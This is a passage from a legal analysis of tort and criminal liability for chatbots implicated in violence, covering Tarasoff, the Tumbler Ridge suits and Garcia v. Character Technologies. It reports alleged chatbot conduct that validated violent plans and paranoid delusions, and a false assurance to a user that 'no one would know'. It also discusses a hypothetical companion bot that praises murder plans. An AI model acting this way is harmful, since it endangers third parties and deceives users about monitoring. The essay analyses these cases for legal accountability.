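They still conclude that punishing AI is not justified, because it would require radical legal changes, could blur what punishment means, and might lead to demands for AI rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, and possibly broader civil liability. The companion chatbot example may not be a Hard AI Crime, because a jury could find that the manager was reckless.

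Gervais and Nay likewise reject Hallevy's proposal to treat the AI system as the offender, since nobody can deter or shame it. They compare AI with animals. When a dangerous dog bites someone, the law holds its keeper liable, whatever the dog intended. The case for holding a chatbot's makers responsible is stronger in one respect, because they chose its objective, while a dog's keeper did not design the dog.

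### Whether the label lets people escape

Talking about what a chatbot intended could help the people behind it. The manager's lawyer might tell a jury that the machine, not anyone at the company, came up with the encouragement. Jurors might be receptive, since Ashton and Franklin cite research suggesting that laypeople are comfortable calling algorithms deceptive.

Gervais and Nay think it is more dangerous to treat the software's behaviour as legally irrelevant, because developers, deployers and users can then each blame its autonomy. They would have courts attribute the behaviour, separately for each legal doctrine, to the people or companies responsible for the system. The system would not become a legal person with the right to sue or own property. Mukherjee and Chang find a precedent for liability without personhood in Roman law. Enslaved people were not legal persons, but masters were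 liable for business that the people they enslaved conducted. A master who had ordered a transaction was liable in full, while one who had only entrusted a fund to the enslaved person was liable up to the fund's value.

This reply works best in a civil claim against the chatbot company, because a court can order the company to pay even if no employee is at fault. It would not be enough to convict the manager of murder, because the prosecutor would still have to prove the manager's own state of mind.

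## Negligence and the duty to protect third parties

A family can win a negligence suit without proving that anyone intended the victim's death. It must prove that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to act reasonably, and breached it. It must also prove that the breach caused harm for which courts award compensation.

When a company's customer attacks a stranger and the stranger sues the company, the main dispute is usually whether the company owed the stranger a duty of care. Duty is rarely disputed after a car crash, because drivers owe one to everyone on the road. A judge who finds that the company owed no duty can dismiss the claim before a jury sees evidence such as the company's emails.

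### Other people's crimes

American law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else. A man who overhears a murder plot in a bar and goes home without calling the police is not liable to the victim's family. The main exception is for special relationships, in which the defendant has some control over the attacker or some responsibility for the victim. Jailers have such a relationship with prisoners, and schools with their pupils.

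The California Supreme Court applied this exception to psychotherapy in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from a summer abroad. He did not name her, but her parents alleged that the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. At the psychologist's request, the campus police detained Poddar, then let him go because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her in October 1969.

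The court held that if a therapist concludes that a patient is a serious danger to someone, or should have by the standards of his profession, he must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim or telling the police. The court accepted that therapists are poor at predicting violence and that patients need confidentiality, but it gave more weight to the danger to life. The campus police owed Tarasoff no duty because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. *Tarasoff* therefore does not oblige everyone who learns of a threat to act on it.

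California later limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if released. The county released him, and he killed a five-year-old boy within a day. The state's Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because he had not threatened any particular child. A California statute now makes therapists liable only if the patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

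### Creating a danger

The rule about strangers protects people who fail to stop a danger, but not people who create one. In 1970 a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced each other to find him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station argued that it had no duty to control its listeners. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. The court reasoned that the station was liable for the risk its own contest had created, so the driver's family did not need to show a special relationship.

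A company that runs a recommendation feed has a stronger defense against a negligence claim than the radio station did. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man used a website to find a heroin dealer and died because the drug contained fentanyl. The site had recommended discussion groups to him and emailed him when someone replied to his post. A federal appeals court held that the company owed him no duty because these functions treated all content alike and did not create the risk. This reasoning resembles the Supreme Court's description of algorithms as "agnostic" in *Taamneh*, and both are equally hard to apply to a chatbot that writes its own words.

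Some claimants also rely on negligent entrustment, which means giving a dangerous thing to someone who is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. In *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), an anonymous woman sues OpenAI for both negligent entrustment and ordinary negligence. Her lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), say that ChatGPT helped her former partner produce fake psychological reports, which he used to harass her. They allege that OpenAI's safety system had flagged him for "mass casualty weapons" before a human reviewer restored his account. If that is true, OpenAI's wrong would include giving him back the product as well as failing to warn her.

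### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The largest test of these duties so far comes from lawsuits against OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Much of what the public knows about the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT comes from the plaintiffs' complaints, and no court has yet assessed their account.

*‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) reports from those complaints that in the spring of 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT she thought about carrying out "a mass casualty attack". The chatbot allegedly answered that violent thoughts without any intention of acting on them were more common than people realized. She replied that she enjoyed the thoughts and sometimes considered acting on them. In another conversation, she said she had access to firearms, and ChatGPT allegedly told her that she had "bridged fantasy and reality" and that this was dangerous.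 When she wrote about attacking West Edmonton Mall and asked what would stop her, it allegedly replied that it was taking her seriously, but also said, "I'm not calling the cops."

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the lawsuits described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The plaintiffs say the company's investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police. It has defended that decision by citing users' privacy and saying its leaders did not think the messages pointed to an imminent threat, according to Futurism.

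Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it learned of this account only after the shooting. The plaintiffs reply that she had no safeguards to evade, because she followed the company's own instructions for opening a new account after a ban. According to the complaints, she asked ChatGPT about six months before the attack whether people would idolize her for a mass shooting.

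On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, killed five students and an education assistant, and shot herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that 27 people were wounded. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not reported the account it had banned the previous June.

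### The lawsuits

The parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first suit in March 2026, in the British Columbia Supreme Court. According to Fortune (2026), they alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the attacker was using ChatGPT to plan. On 29 April, families filed seven suits against OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. They chose California partly because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering, their Vancouver law firm told Darpan Magazine (2026). The claims include negligence, wrongful death, product liability, unfair competition, and aiding and abetting.

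Thirty more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. They also alleged that the team that had overruled the investigators answered to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and was worried about publicity. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

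The province itself sued on 21 September. Its lawyers wrote, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the province filed in the United States because OpenAI made its decision there. If the province wins, it plans to put the money toward support for the town, including a new school.

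The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI both of failing to report a dangerous person and of making that person more dangerous. OpenAI's failure to call the police supports only the first accusation, which requires a duty like the one in *Tarasoff*, because people do not normally have to report strangers. On the second, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the family of Maya Gebala, a wounded 12-year-old, alleges that OpenAI built its GPT-4o model to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate" violent thoughts. That accusation is closer to *Weirum*, and a ruling that OpenAI never had to call the police would not defeat it.

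The alleged promise not to call the police could matter to both accusations. It was something the product did, so OpenAI cannot describe it as a mere failure to act. But Van Rootselaar had already pointed out that a bot could not call anyone, so the promise may have made little difference to her. ChatGPT also allegedly told her that she could say anything and "no one would know", which was untrue because OpenAI's software scanned conversations and its staff could read them.

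### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI first tried to move the cases to British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, by asking the U.S. court in September to dismiss them. It argued that the shooting raised questions about the province's police, schools, mental-health care and gun laws (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

Canadian law would not necessarily make it easier for OpenAI to deny a duty, even if it limits damages. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a couple who hosted a New Year's party owed no duty to a teenager whom a drunk guest paralysed in a car crash. But the court said that a duty to act can arise when someone invites others into a risk that he created or controls, or runs a business with responsibilities to the public. A chatbot company fits those categories much more easily than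 the hosts of a private party do.

In December OpenAI argued in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits that it had no duty to warn. It told the court that it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person", according to a TechCrunch report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). In the suit over the Florida State University shooting, Law360 reports, the company similarly argues that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

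This defence is strong against a claim that relies only on *Tarasoff*. A therapist examines a patient, belongs to a profession with standards for judging danger and can sometimes have the patient committed to hospital, whereas OpenAI could close an account. Johnson reports that the targets in the chats included the Edmonton mall and a high-rise in Calgary, neither of which Van Rootselaar attacked, and *Thompson* found no duty toward an unidentified member of a large group. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI employed people to assess threats, who had reached a conclusion. Calling the RCMP also did not require knowing which building she would choose.

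OpenAI also defends what ChatGPT said. It accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says the chatbot refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The company adds that she disliked later updates to ChatGPT and that her use of it then fell by more than 90%.

A jury could see those numbers as evidence of reasonable care, which is relevant to breach. They are much weaker evidence that OpenAI owed no duty. They may also help the plaintiffs, because 1,800 refusals mean that the company's own software classed at least 1,800 of one teenager's requests as unacceptable. A jury would also want to know what ChatGPT wrote when it did not refuse.

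OpenAI asked the court to keep the conversations sealed, citing the police investigation, a US statute on stored communications and British Columbia's privacy law. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused a blanket seal, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and newspapers and magazines had already published many of the messages. She allowed narrow redactions, including for advice on making weapons, and postponed a decision on the complete logs. The complaints became public on 8 December.

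Corley also described ChatGPT's responses to someone who said she was a minor with mental-health problems as "a central issue" in the cases. That is some indication that Corley thinks the cases are about more than a telephone call, but she did not decide in the order whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty. As of 8 December, the court had not ruled on OpenAI's motions to dismiss.

### Whether monitoring creates a duty

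OpenAI knew about Van Rootselaar only because it read her messages. If reading them made the company responsible for her victims, a competitor that never reads its users' messages would face less risk of lawsuits, even though it would be more dangerous to the public.

American courts sometimes hold that a person who volunteers to protect others must do it carefully. The volunteer is usually liable only if his carelessness made the danger worse or if someone relied on him and so took fewer precautions. The plaintiffs would struggle to meet either condition. Banning the teenager's account left the danger roughly unchanged, and the school had no reason to know that a company in San Francisco was screening her messages. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and claimed to protect the general public, which may be an attempt to show reliance.

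A duty that depends on knowledge can discourage companies from looking, and Congress has accepted that risk in another field. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, but does not require them to search for it. Many large services search anyway. A chatbot company facing dozens of lawsuits over one account it reviewed might choose not to search.

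*Tarasoff* reduces the problem for therapists by making them liable for what they should have realized as well as for what they knew. Applying that standard to chatbots would in effect require companies to screen private conversations. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, wants legislatures to require companies to report violent threats because, he told Bond, the only people now watching the safety systems "are the same people who make money from it". But if the law required companies to report threats without requiring them to look for any, they would still have an incentive not to look.

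A duty to design the product with care avoids this weakness because it applies whether or not anyone later reads the conversations. As with criminal negligence, a failure to test would count against the company.

### Privacy and false alarms

A duty to report would affect many people who were never going to hurt anyone. The figures that follow are invented. Suppose that 10 of the companion chatbot's 40 million users will attack someone this year, and that a program scanning every conversation flags 90% of them. Suppose also that it wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag 9 attackers and about 40,000 other people, so the chance that a flagged user was an attacker would be

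$$\frac{9}{9 + 40{,}000} \approx 0.02\%$$

If the company reported everyone on that list, the police would visit about 4,400 people for each attacker they found.

Human review reduces false alarms. Suppose that all 10 attackers are among the 2,000 users who threaten a named person, and that trained staff who read those conversations correctly identify 8 of the 10 but wrongly flag a tenth of the other users. They would report 207 people, of whom 8, or about one in 26, would attack someone. A police force could check on 207 people. But 199 of them would be visited by officers over something they told a chatbot in private, though they were not going to attack anyone, and two attackers would go unreported.

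Some of those people might also stop confiding in anyone. In *Tarasoff*, a dissenting judge warned that patients would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, and that this might increase violence. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards tested this by comparing American states that had adopted different rules at different times. He estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. A single study like this cannot rule out other differences between the states, and chatbot users are not psychiatric patients, but the result is a reason to doubt that more reporting always saves lives. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Brumfiel that overly strict regulation could also make chatbots less useful to people who need them.

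These objections are much stronger against a duty to scan and report everything than against the plaintiffs' case in Tumbler Ridge. If the complaints are right, trained staff had already read the messages and judged the threat credible. To decide whether it was unreasonable to ignore their advice, a jury would need to know how many other accounts the same team had found equally alarming, and how many of those users went on to attack anyone.

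False alarms also do far less harm when the chatbot only changes its reply than when police go to the user's home. A novelist whose murder scene sets off a false alarm may have to read an unwanted suggestion to take a break.

### Duty and breach in the companion chatbot example

The neighbour's family in the companion chatbot example could argue that the company should have warned him. Their case is stronger than the Tumbler Ridge families' in one respect, because the user repeatedly threatened an identifiable man. But no employee of the company had read the threats, whereas the therapist in *Tarasoff* had heard the threat himself. The family would have to persuade a court that a business which invites lonely people to confide in it must also watch for danger, a duty well beyond the one in *Tarasoff*.

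The family would do better to argue that the company created a risk by releasing a chatbot that it knew would endorse violence. The company would reply that the neighbour never used its product and that the teenagers in *Weirum* were careless drivers, whereas the user chose to kill. The first point is weak, since the driver who died in *Weirum* had nothing to do with the radio contest. The second is stronger, because courts are more reluctant to hold a business responsible for a deliberate crime. But a crime does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime is what made its conduct negligent. When California courts decide whether a duty exists, they also ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so the family need not show that anyone at the company could have predicted this killing.

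If the court found a duty, the family would have a good case on breach. The manager knew about the 600 endorsements a year and rejected a fix because it shortened sessions. The company could point to the 1,400 conversations in which the chatbot discouraged violence or changed the subject, much as OpenAI points to its refusals. But the manager's decision concerned the other 600, and the jury would only have to find that a reasonable company would have done more about them. Comparing the cost of the fix with the harm it would avoid is also central to product liability.

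The warning claim would be much stronger if the tester had seen this user's threats while reviewing conversations and the manager had decided to tell no one. The company would then have known who was in danger and from whom, as the therapist in *Tarasoff* did. Its lawyers would probably still argue that a chatbot company is not a therapist, but they would find it harder to explain to a jury why the company warned no one.

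## Product liability for a defective design

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries that a defective product causes. If the neighbour's family in the companion chatbot example sued for product liability instead of negligence, the jury would judge the chatbot rather than the manager's decision. The family would allege a design defect, a flaw in the product's plan that affects every copy. A single bottle that leaves the factory cracked has a manufacturing defect instead.

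Product liability is often strict. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that many courts follow, makes the seller of a defective product liable even if he took all possible care. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, wrote in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) that strict liability is "not a question of fault". This liability reflects a decision that businesses can best bear the cost of accidents from complicated products, because consumers cannot protect themselves against some defects.

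Two years before the Indiana jury acquitted Ford, a California jury in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* awarded about $2.5 million in compensation to a boy severely burned in a Pinto fire. The jurors heard that changes costing a few dollars a car would have made the fuel tank safer, and they could hold Ford liable without finding that anyone there had committed a crime.

### Whether software is a product

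Lawyers for a chatbot company will usually argue first that a chatbot is not a product, and they are likely to cite *Winter*. In that case, two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had checked in *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book, and lost. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas are not. It also reasoned that some people would stop sharing ideas if they had to pay for every injury their words led to, however careful they had been.

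Courts had already treated aeronautical charts as products. The Ninth Circuit compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool that can lead someone over a cliff if it malfunctions. It compared the mushroom book to a book on how to use a compass. The court also suggested in passing that malfunctioning software might count as a product, like the compass. A companion chatbot is hard to classify this way because it is a working tool but produces only words.

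The court also distinguished *Weirum*, the radio contest case, because the station's live broadcasts had intensified the chase. A chatbot that answers a man's threats for weeks is closer to those broadcasts than to a reference book.

Other courts have applied similar reasoning after killings. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court held that the ideas in video games, films and websites were not products, even if they had led a customer to kill. *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020) concerned a formula that estimates the danger of releasing a defendant before trial. A New Jersey court released a man who allegedly murdered June Rodgers's son days later, and she sued the foundation responsible for the formula. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of her claim because the foundation did not distribute the formula commercially and because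 a formula that provides guidance is neither tangible property nor anything like it.

*Rodgers* is of limited use to a chatbot company. The decision is not binding precedent, Rodgers hardly contested either point, and a company that markets its chatbot to the public cannot argue that the chatbot was not distributed commercially.

The Ninth Circuit was more receptive to a claim about software in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car ran off the road and hit a tree after travelling at up to 123 miles per hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened Snapchat, a photo-sharing app, and used a filter that recorded his speed. The app also gave out trophies without telling users how to earn them. The parents of two of the men alleged that many users suspected they would earn a reward for reaching 100 miles per hour, and that Snap knew or should have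 known this.

The court allowed the suit to proceed. It treated Snap as a product designer whose filter and rewards had allegedly worked together to encourage speeding, and held that Section 230 did not protect the company from that claim. The parents did not need to show that Snap wanted anyone to crash. But the court did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the deaths. And because the parents had sued for negligent design, the court did not have to decide whether an app is a product under strict liability law.

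### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered whether a chatbot app is a product. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, who began using the Character.AI app in April 2023, when he was 14. Her complaint says that he became addicted to talking with its fictional characters, especially one from *Game of Thrones*, and that his mental health and schoolwork declined. In February 2024, he asked that character what it would think if he came home to it right away, and it urged him to. He killed himself moments later. The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case before either side had presented evidence, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

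Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its defects, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged design defects included failing to check users' ages, providing no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and programming characters to have human mannerisms. She relied partly on a Florida decision that Lyft's app was a product, in a case where a man claimed the app had distracted the driver who hit him. She also cited a federal ruling from California that compared functions of social media platforms to tangible products.

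The distinction works well for a missing age check, which is unrelated to any particular message. It is harder to apply when the alleged defect is a tendency to say certain things. Conway reasoned that Sewell's harmful conversations were possible only because of the app's design defects. But a violent idea in a video game also reaches the player through the game's design, and courts have refused to call such ideas products.

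The family in the companion chatbot example would therefore do best to argue that the design was defective because the company tuned the chatbot on ratings and session length and released it without the fix. The company would answer that the family is really complaining about what the chatbot said.

The defendants in *Garcia* also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the output to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions to AI.

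Free-speech advocates objected to Conway's ruling. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the civil liberties group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling "misses the mark". But Conway had not finally rejected the free-speech defence, so the company could have raised it again.

Conway allowed most of Garcia's other claims to continue. On negligence, she found no legal authority for a special relationship based on the company's control of its app. But she held that by releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control, which was enough for a duty of care. She also allowed claims for failure to warn, deceptive practices, unjust enrichment and violation of a Florida statute on sexual conduct online.

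Google, another defendant, could be liable as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that the underlying model came from Google. It could also be liable for aiding and abetting, because it had allegedly tailored its computing services to Character Technologies' needs, whereas the companies in *Taamneh* had offered everyone the same service. Conway rejected only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because she found no conduct that was outrageous enough and none that targeted Garcia herself.

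In January 2026, Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. They did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports.

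A settlement does not resolve legal questions, so *Garcia* remains one trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations. Eric Goldman had suggested in a 2025 blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that early wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope.

### Two tests for a defective design

If a court accepts that the companion chatbot is a product, the neighbour's family must still show that its design is defective. American courts use two main tests. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product, used in a foreseeable way, is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, taking into account the cost of a safer design. Negligent design cases involve a similar question, which the Ninth Circuit described in *Lemmon* as whether a reasonable person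 would conclude that the foreseeable harm outweighs the product's utility.

The consumer expectations test suits failures that anyone can recognize, such as a car that explodes while stopped at a traffic light. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court held that the test does not suit a technical dispute about how a car's frame should perform in a particular collision. Jurors would not need an engineer to tell them that a chatbot people use for company and advice should not praise a plan to kill someone. But the company could argue that people expect chatbots to flatter them, and that only experts can say whether a system with 40 million users could avoid every such reply.

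The neighbour was not a consumer of the chatbot, but that would not necessarily defeat the claim. In *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976), the Florida Supreme Court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders after a reversing road grader ran over a woman. Every other state that had faced the issue had done the same. The company would reply that its case is different because the user chose to kill, which is an argument about causation.

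### The cost of the fix and the harm it prevents

Under the risk-utility test, the figures in the tester's report become important evidence. The fix would prevent 540 of the 600 endorsements each year and cost $6 million. Suppose that one endorsement in 500 leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, and that each attack causes $15 million of harm. In millions of dollars, the harm that the fix would avoid each year is

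$$540 \times \frac{1}{500} \times 15 = 16.2$$

In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability and size of the loss it would prevent. By the same reasoning, the design here is defective because the avoidable harm is far greater than the cost of the fix. If only one endorsement in 5,000 leads to an attack, the avoidable harm falls to $1.62 million, which is less than the cost of the fix, and the design is not defective. The two amounts are equal when one endorsement in 1,350 leads to an attack.

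The company does not know how often an endorsement leads to an attack, and one year of records might not be enough to tell. If one endorsement in 500 led to an attack, a year with 600 endorsements would still have about a 30% chance of passing without one. Three such years in a row would be better evidence of a lower rate, because at one in 500 the chance of that would be only about 3%. Jurors who thought rates of one in 500 and one in 5,000 equally likely would estimate the avoidable harm at about $8.9 million a year, so they would still find the design defective.

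The two sides would also argue about which costs to count. The fix shortens sessions, and the company would want to add any lost revenue to the $6 million. If that revenue exceeded $10.2 million, the design would pass even at one attack per 500 endorsements. A jury might refuse to count money the company makes by prolonging conversations about murder. But the fix could also interrupt a novelist, or a man who only wants to complain about his boss, and that would be a real loss to users.

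Such calculations can anger jurors. In *Grimshaw*, the jury added $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million. The company's state of mind matters for punitive damages. To win them in California, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include consciously disregarding other people's safety. The family could prove a design defect without showing why the manager rejected the fix, but that reason would be central to a claim for punitive damages.

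### Proving a safer alternative

States disagree about whether the plaintiff must prove that a safer design was possible. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, published in 1998, generally requires the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design, and a Texas statute imposes a similar requirement. Florida's Supreme Court declined to adopt that requirement in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), preferring the consumer expectations test.

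California's version of the risk-utility test is more favourable to plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. The court reasoned that manufacturers hold most of the technical evidence. Because the attack rate is unknown, a prosecutor would find it hard to prove that the companion chatbot company acted knowingly or recklessly. Under *Barker*, the same lack of data would hurt the company, which would need evidence that the rate was low.

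An engineer can often identify the part of a car that failed and design a better one. A trained AI system may have no separate part that produces endorsements of violence, because the tendency can come from the training as a whole. Changing the training may also have unexpected effects, as OpenAI found with its April 2025 update. An expert who only proposes a different training objective has therefore not shown that the resulting chatbot would be safer or as useful.

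An expert could more easily compare the released chatbot with an earlier version, or with the same chatbot plus the tester's fix. The expert could give both versions the messages from the 2,000 recorded conversations, several times each because a chatbot's replies vary, and count the endorsements from each version. This would measure the difference in the chatbot's behaviour, but not the difference in the number of attacks.

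Even that comparison would be imperfect, because once the chatbot gives a different reply, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer reliably shows what the user would have said. A test on typical conversations might also wrongly suggest that both designs were safe, because a model can learn to encourage violence only with receptive users, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. The family would need records of conversations with angry users, and probably a court order to obtain them.

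In a 2024 Jotwell review, Margot Kaminski discusses Nina Brown's proposal to apply product liability to chatbots that produce defamatory statements. Brown's examples of possible design defects include training a model on false material, favouring sensational content over accuracy and failing to test the system. Tuning a companion chatbot on session length resembles favouring sensational content. Failing to test fits less well as a design defect. An untested product may still be safe, so the failure is better evidence of the company's conduct than of a flaw in the design.

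Kaminski is also unsure whether product liability for speech would survive the Supreme Court's emphasis on the speaker's state of mind in cases such as *Counterman*, though she thinks the Court's reasoning leaves room for it.

### Failure to warn

A product can also be defective because its maker did not warn people about a danger. The plaintiff must show that a proper warning would have prevented the injury. Conway noted in *Garcia* that such a claim fails if the plaintiff did not read the warnings or already knew the risk. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway found this allegation sufficient at that stage.

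A failure-to-warn claim would do little for the neighbour's family. The neighbour would never have seen a notice in the app, and a warning that the chatbot might agree too readily was unlikely to make a man who wanted to kill him stop using it. Such a notice would not necessarily protect the company either. Snap had warned users not to use its speed filter while driving, but the parents in *Lemmon* alleged that the warnings did not work and that Snap should have restricted the filter at dangerous speeds.

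### The social media verdicts

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for the depression and anxiety of a 20-year-old woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jury decided the companies had designed their platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the $6 million award was half compensation and half punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%.

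Good Morning America reports that the jurors answered questions about negligence and failure to warn, and that ten of them sided with the woman on every question. The verdict was therefore not a finding of strict liability for a defective product. Both companies said they would appeal. Meta argued that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

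A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators. That case concerned violations of state protection laws, so it is less relevant to design defects.

The Los Angeles verdict suggests that jurors are willing to blame a company for features that hold people's attention. It helps the neighbour's family less, because the woman in that case was a user herself and no one else's decision to commit murder came between the design and her injury.

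### Lawsuits over killings

The suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg is closer to the companion chatbot example. In August 2025 Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California court that December, alleging that ChatGPT was a defective product that validated Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother. Like the neighbour, Adams was not the chatbot's user.

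OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its sycophantic update could help the estate argue that a safer design was feasible. But the estate would have to show that the version Soelberg used had a similar flaw.

Another suit alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and gave her a "personalized plan" to murder him. The complaint accuses OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

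Victims of the Florida State University shooting have also sued OpenAI in federal court. One survivor, Reese Gourley, also sued more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss three of the suits. It argues that ChatGPT is not a product, "much less a defective one", and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

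OpenAI's argument is strongest against a claim that ChatGPT gave the gunman accurate answers about weapons or timing, because those answers are information, like the contents of the mushroom book. *Garcia* would better support a claim that the app lacked a safeguard to detect when a series of questions pointed toward an attack. But that decision does not bind other judges, so the victims would have to persuade the court to follow it.

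The neighbour's family could more easily answer the point about factual information, because a chatbot that calls a murder plan brave gives the user no facts. They would still have to persuade a court that they were suing over the chatbot's design and not its words.

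## Proving that the system caused the violence

Even if the companion chatbot in the example is defective, the neighbour's family must still prove that the company's fault caused the death. The law divides causation into two parts. Cause in fact means that the killing would not have happened without the fault. Proximate cause limits liability to harms connected closely enough to the defendant's conduct, which often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. If a faulty alarm clock makes a man catch a later train and the train crashes, the fault is a cause in fact of his injuries but not a proximate cause, so the clock's manufacturer would not be liable for them.

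### Whether the killing would have happened anyway

Courts usually decide cause in fact with the but-for test. They ask whether the victim would still have been harmed if the defendant had behaved properly and everything else had stayed the same. In the companion chatbot example, they would ask whether the user would still have killed his neighbour if the manager had released the new version with the fix. The family has to prove that the fix would have caught this conversation and that discouragement from the chatbot would have stopped him.

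The fix stops nine endorsements in ten. Let $p$ be the probability that discouragement would have prevented the killing. If the two questions are independent, the company's fault probably caused the death only if

$$0.9 \times p > 0.5$$

so $p$ must be above about 56%. California's rule in *Barker* does not relieve the family of this burden, because it helps them only once they have proved causation.

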